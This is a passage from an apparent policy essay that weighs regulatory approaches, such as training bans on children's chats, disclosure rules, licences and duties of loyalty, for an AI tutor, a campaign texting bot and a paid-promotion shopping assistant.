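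Most positions would also allow the tutor, but they differ on how it may improve. The model law by Winters and colleagues would forbid companies to train chatbots on children's conversations, so the tutor could not learn from its own pupils. That would protect the pupils' privacy but might leave them with a worse tutor. There is also good reason to begin in lessons. A speaker from the Brookings task force on AI and education says in a 2026 Brookings transcript that narrow uses, often led by teachers, can help, but that children's open-ended use of chatbots is overshadowing those benefits.

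Licences and loyalty duties are hard to apply to the campaign texter, because both would need someone to judge whether persuading a voter is good for that voter. American courts would almost certainly strike down a licence requirement for political argument. Disclosure and spending rules don't require anyone to judge what is good for the voter, but they would allow misleading campaign arguments that are legal and openly sponsored.

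The sharpest conflict is over the shopping assistant. A disclosure rule would permit it, although labels and a warning gave people little protection in the e-book experiment. A duty of loyalty would forbid the operator to talk customers out of a better product because a seller had paid. Under the procedure, the duty of loyalty prevails, because customers who ask for advice expect it to be for their benefit. A shop's chatbot on its own website could still promote the shop's products, because customers know who it works for.
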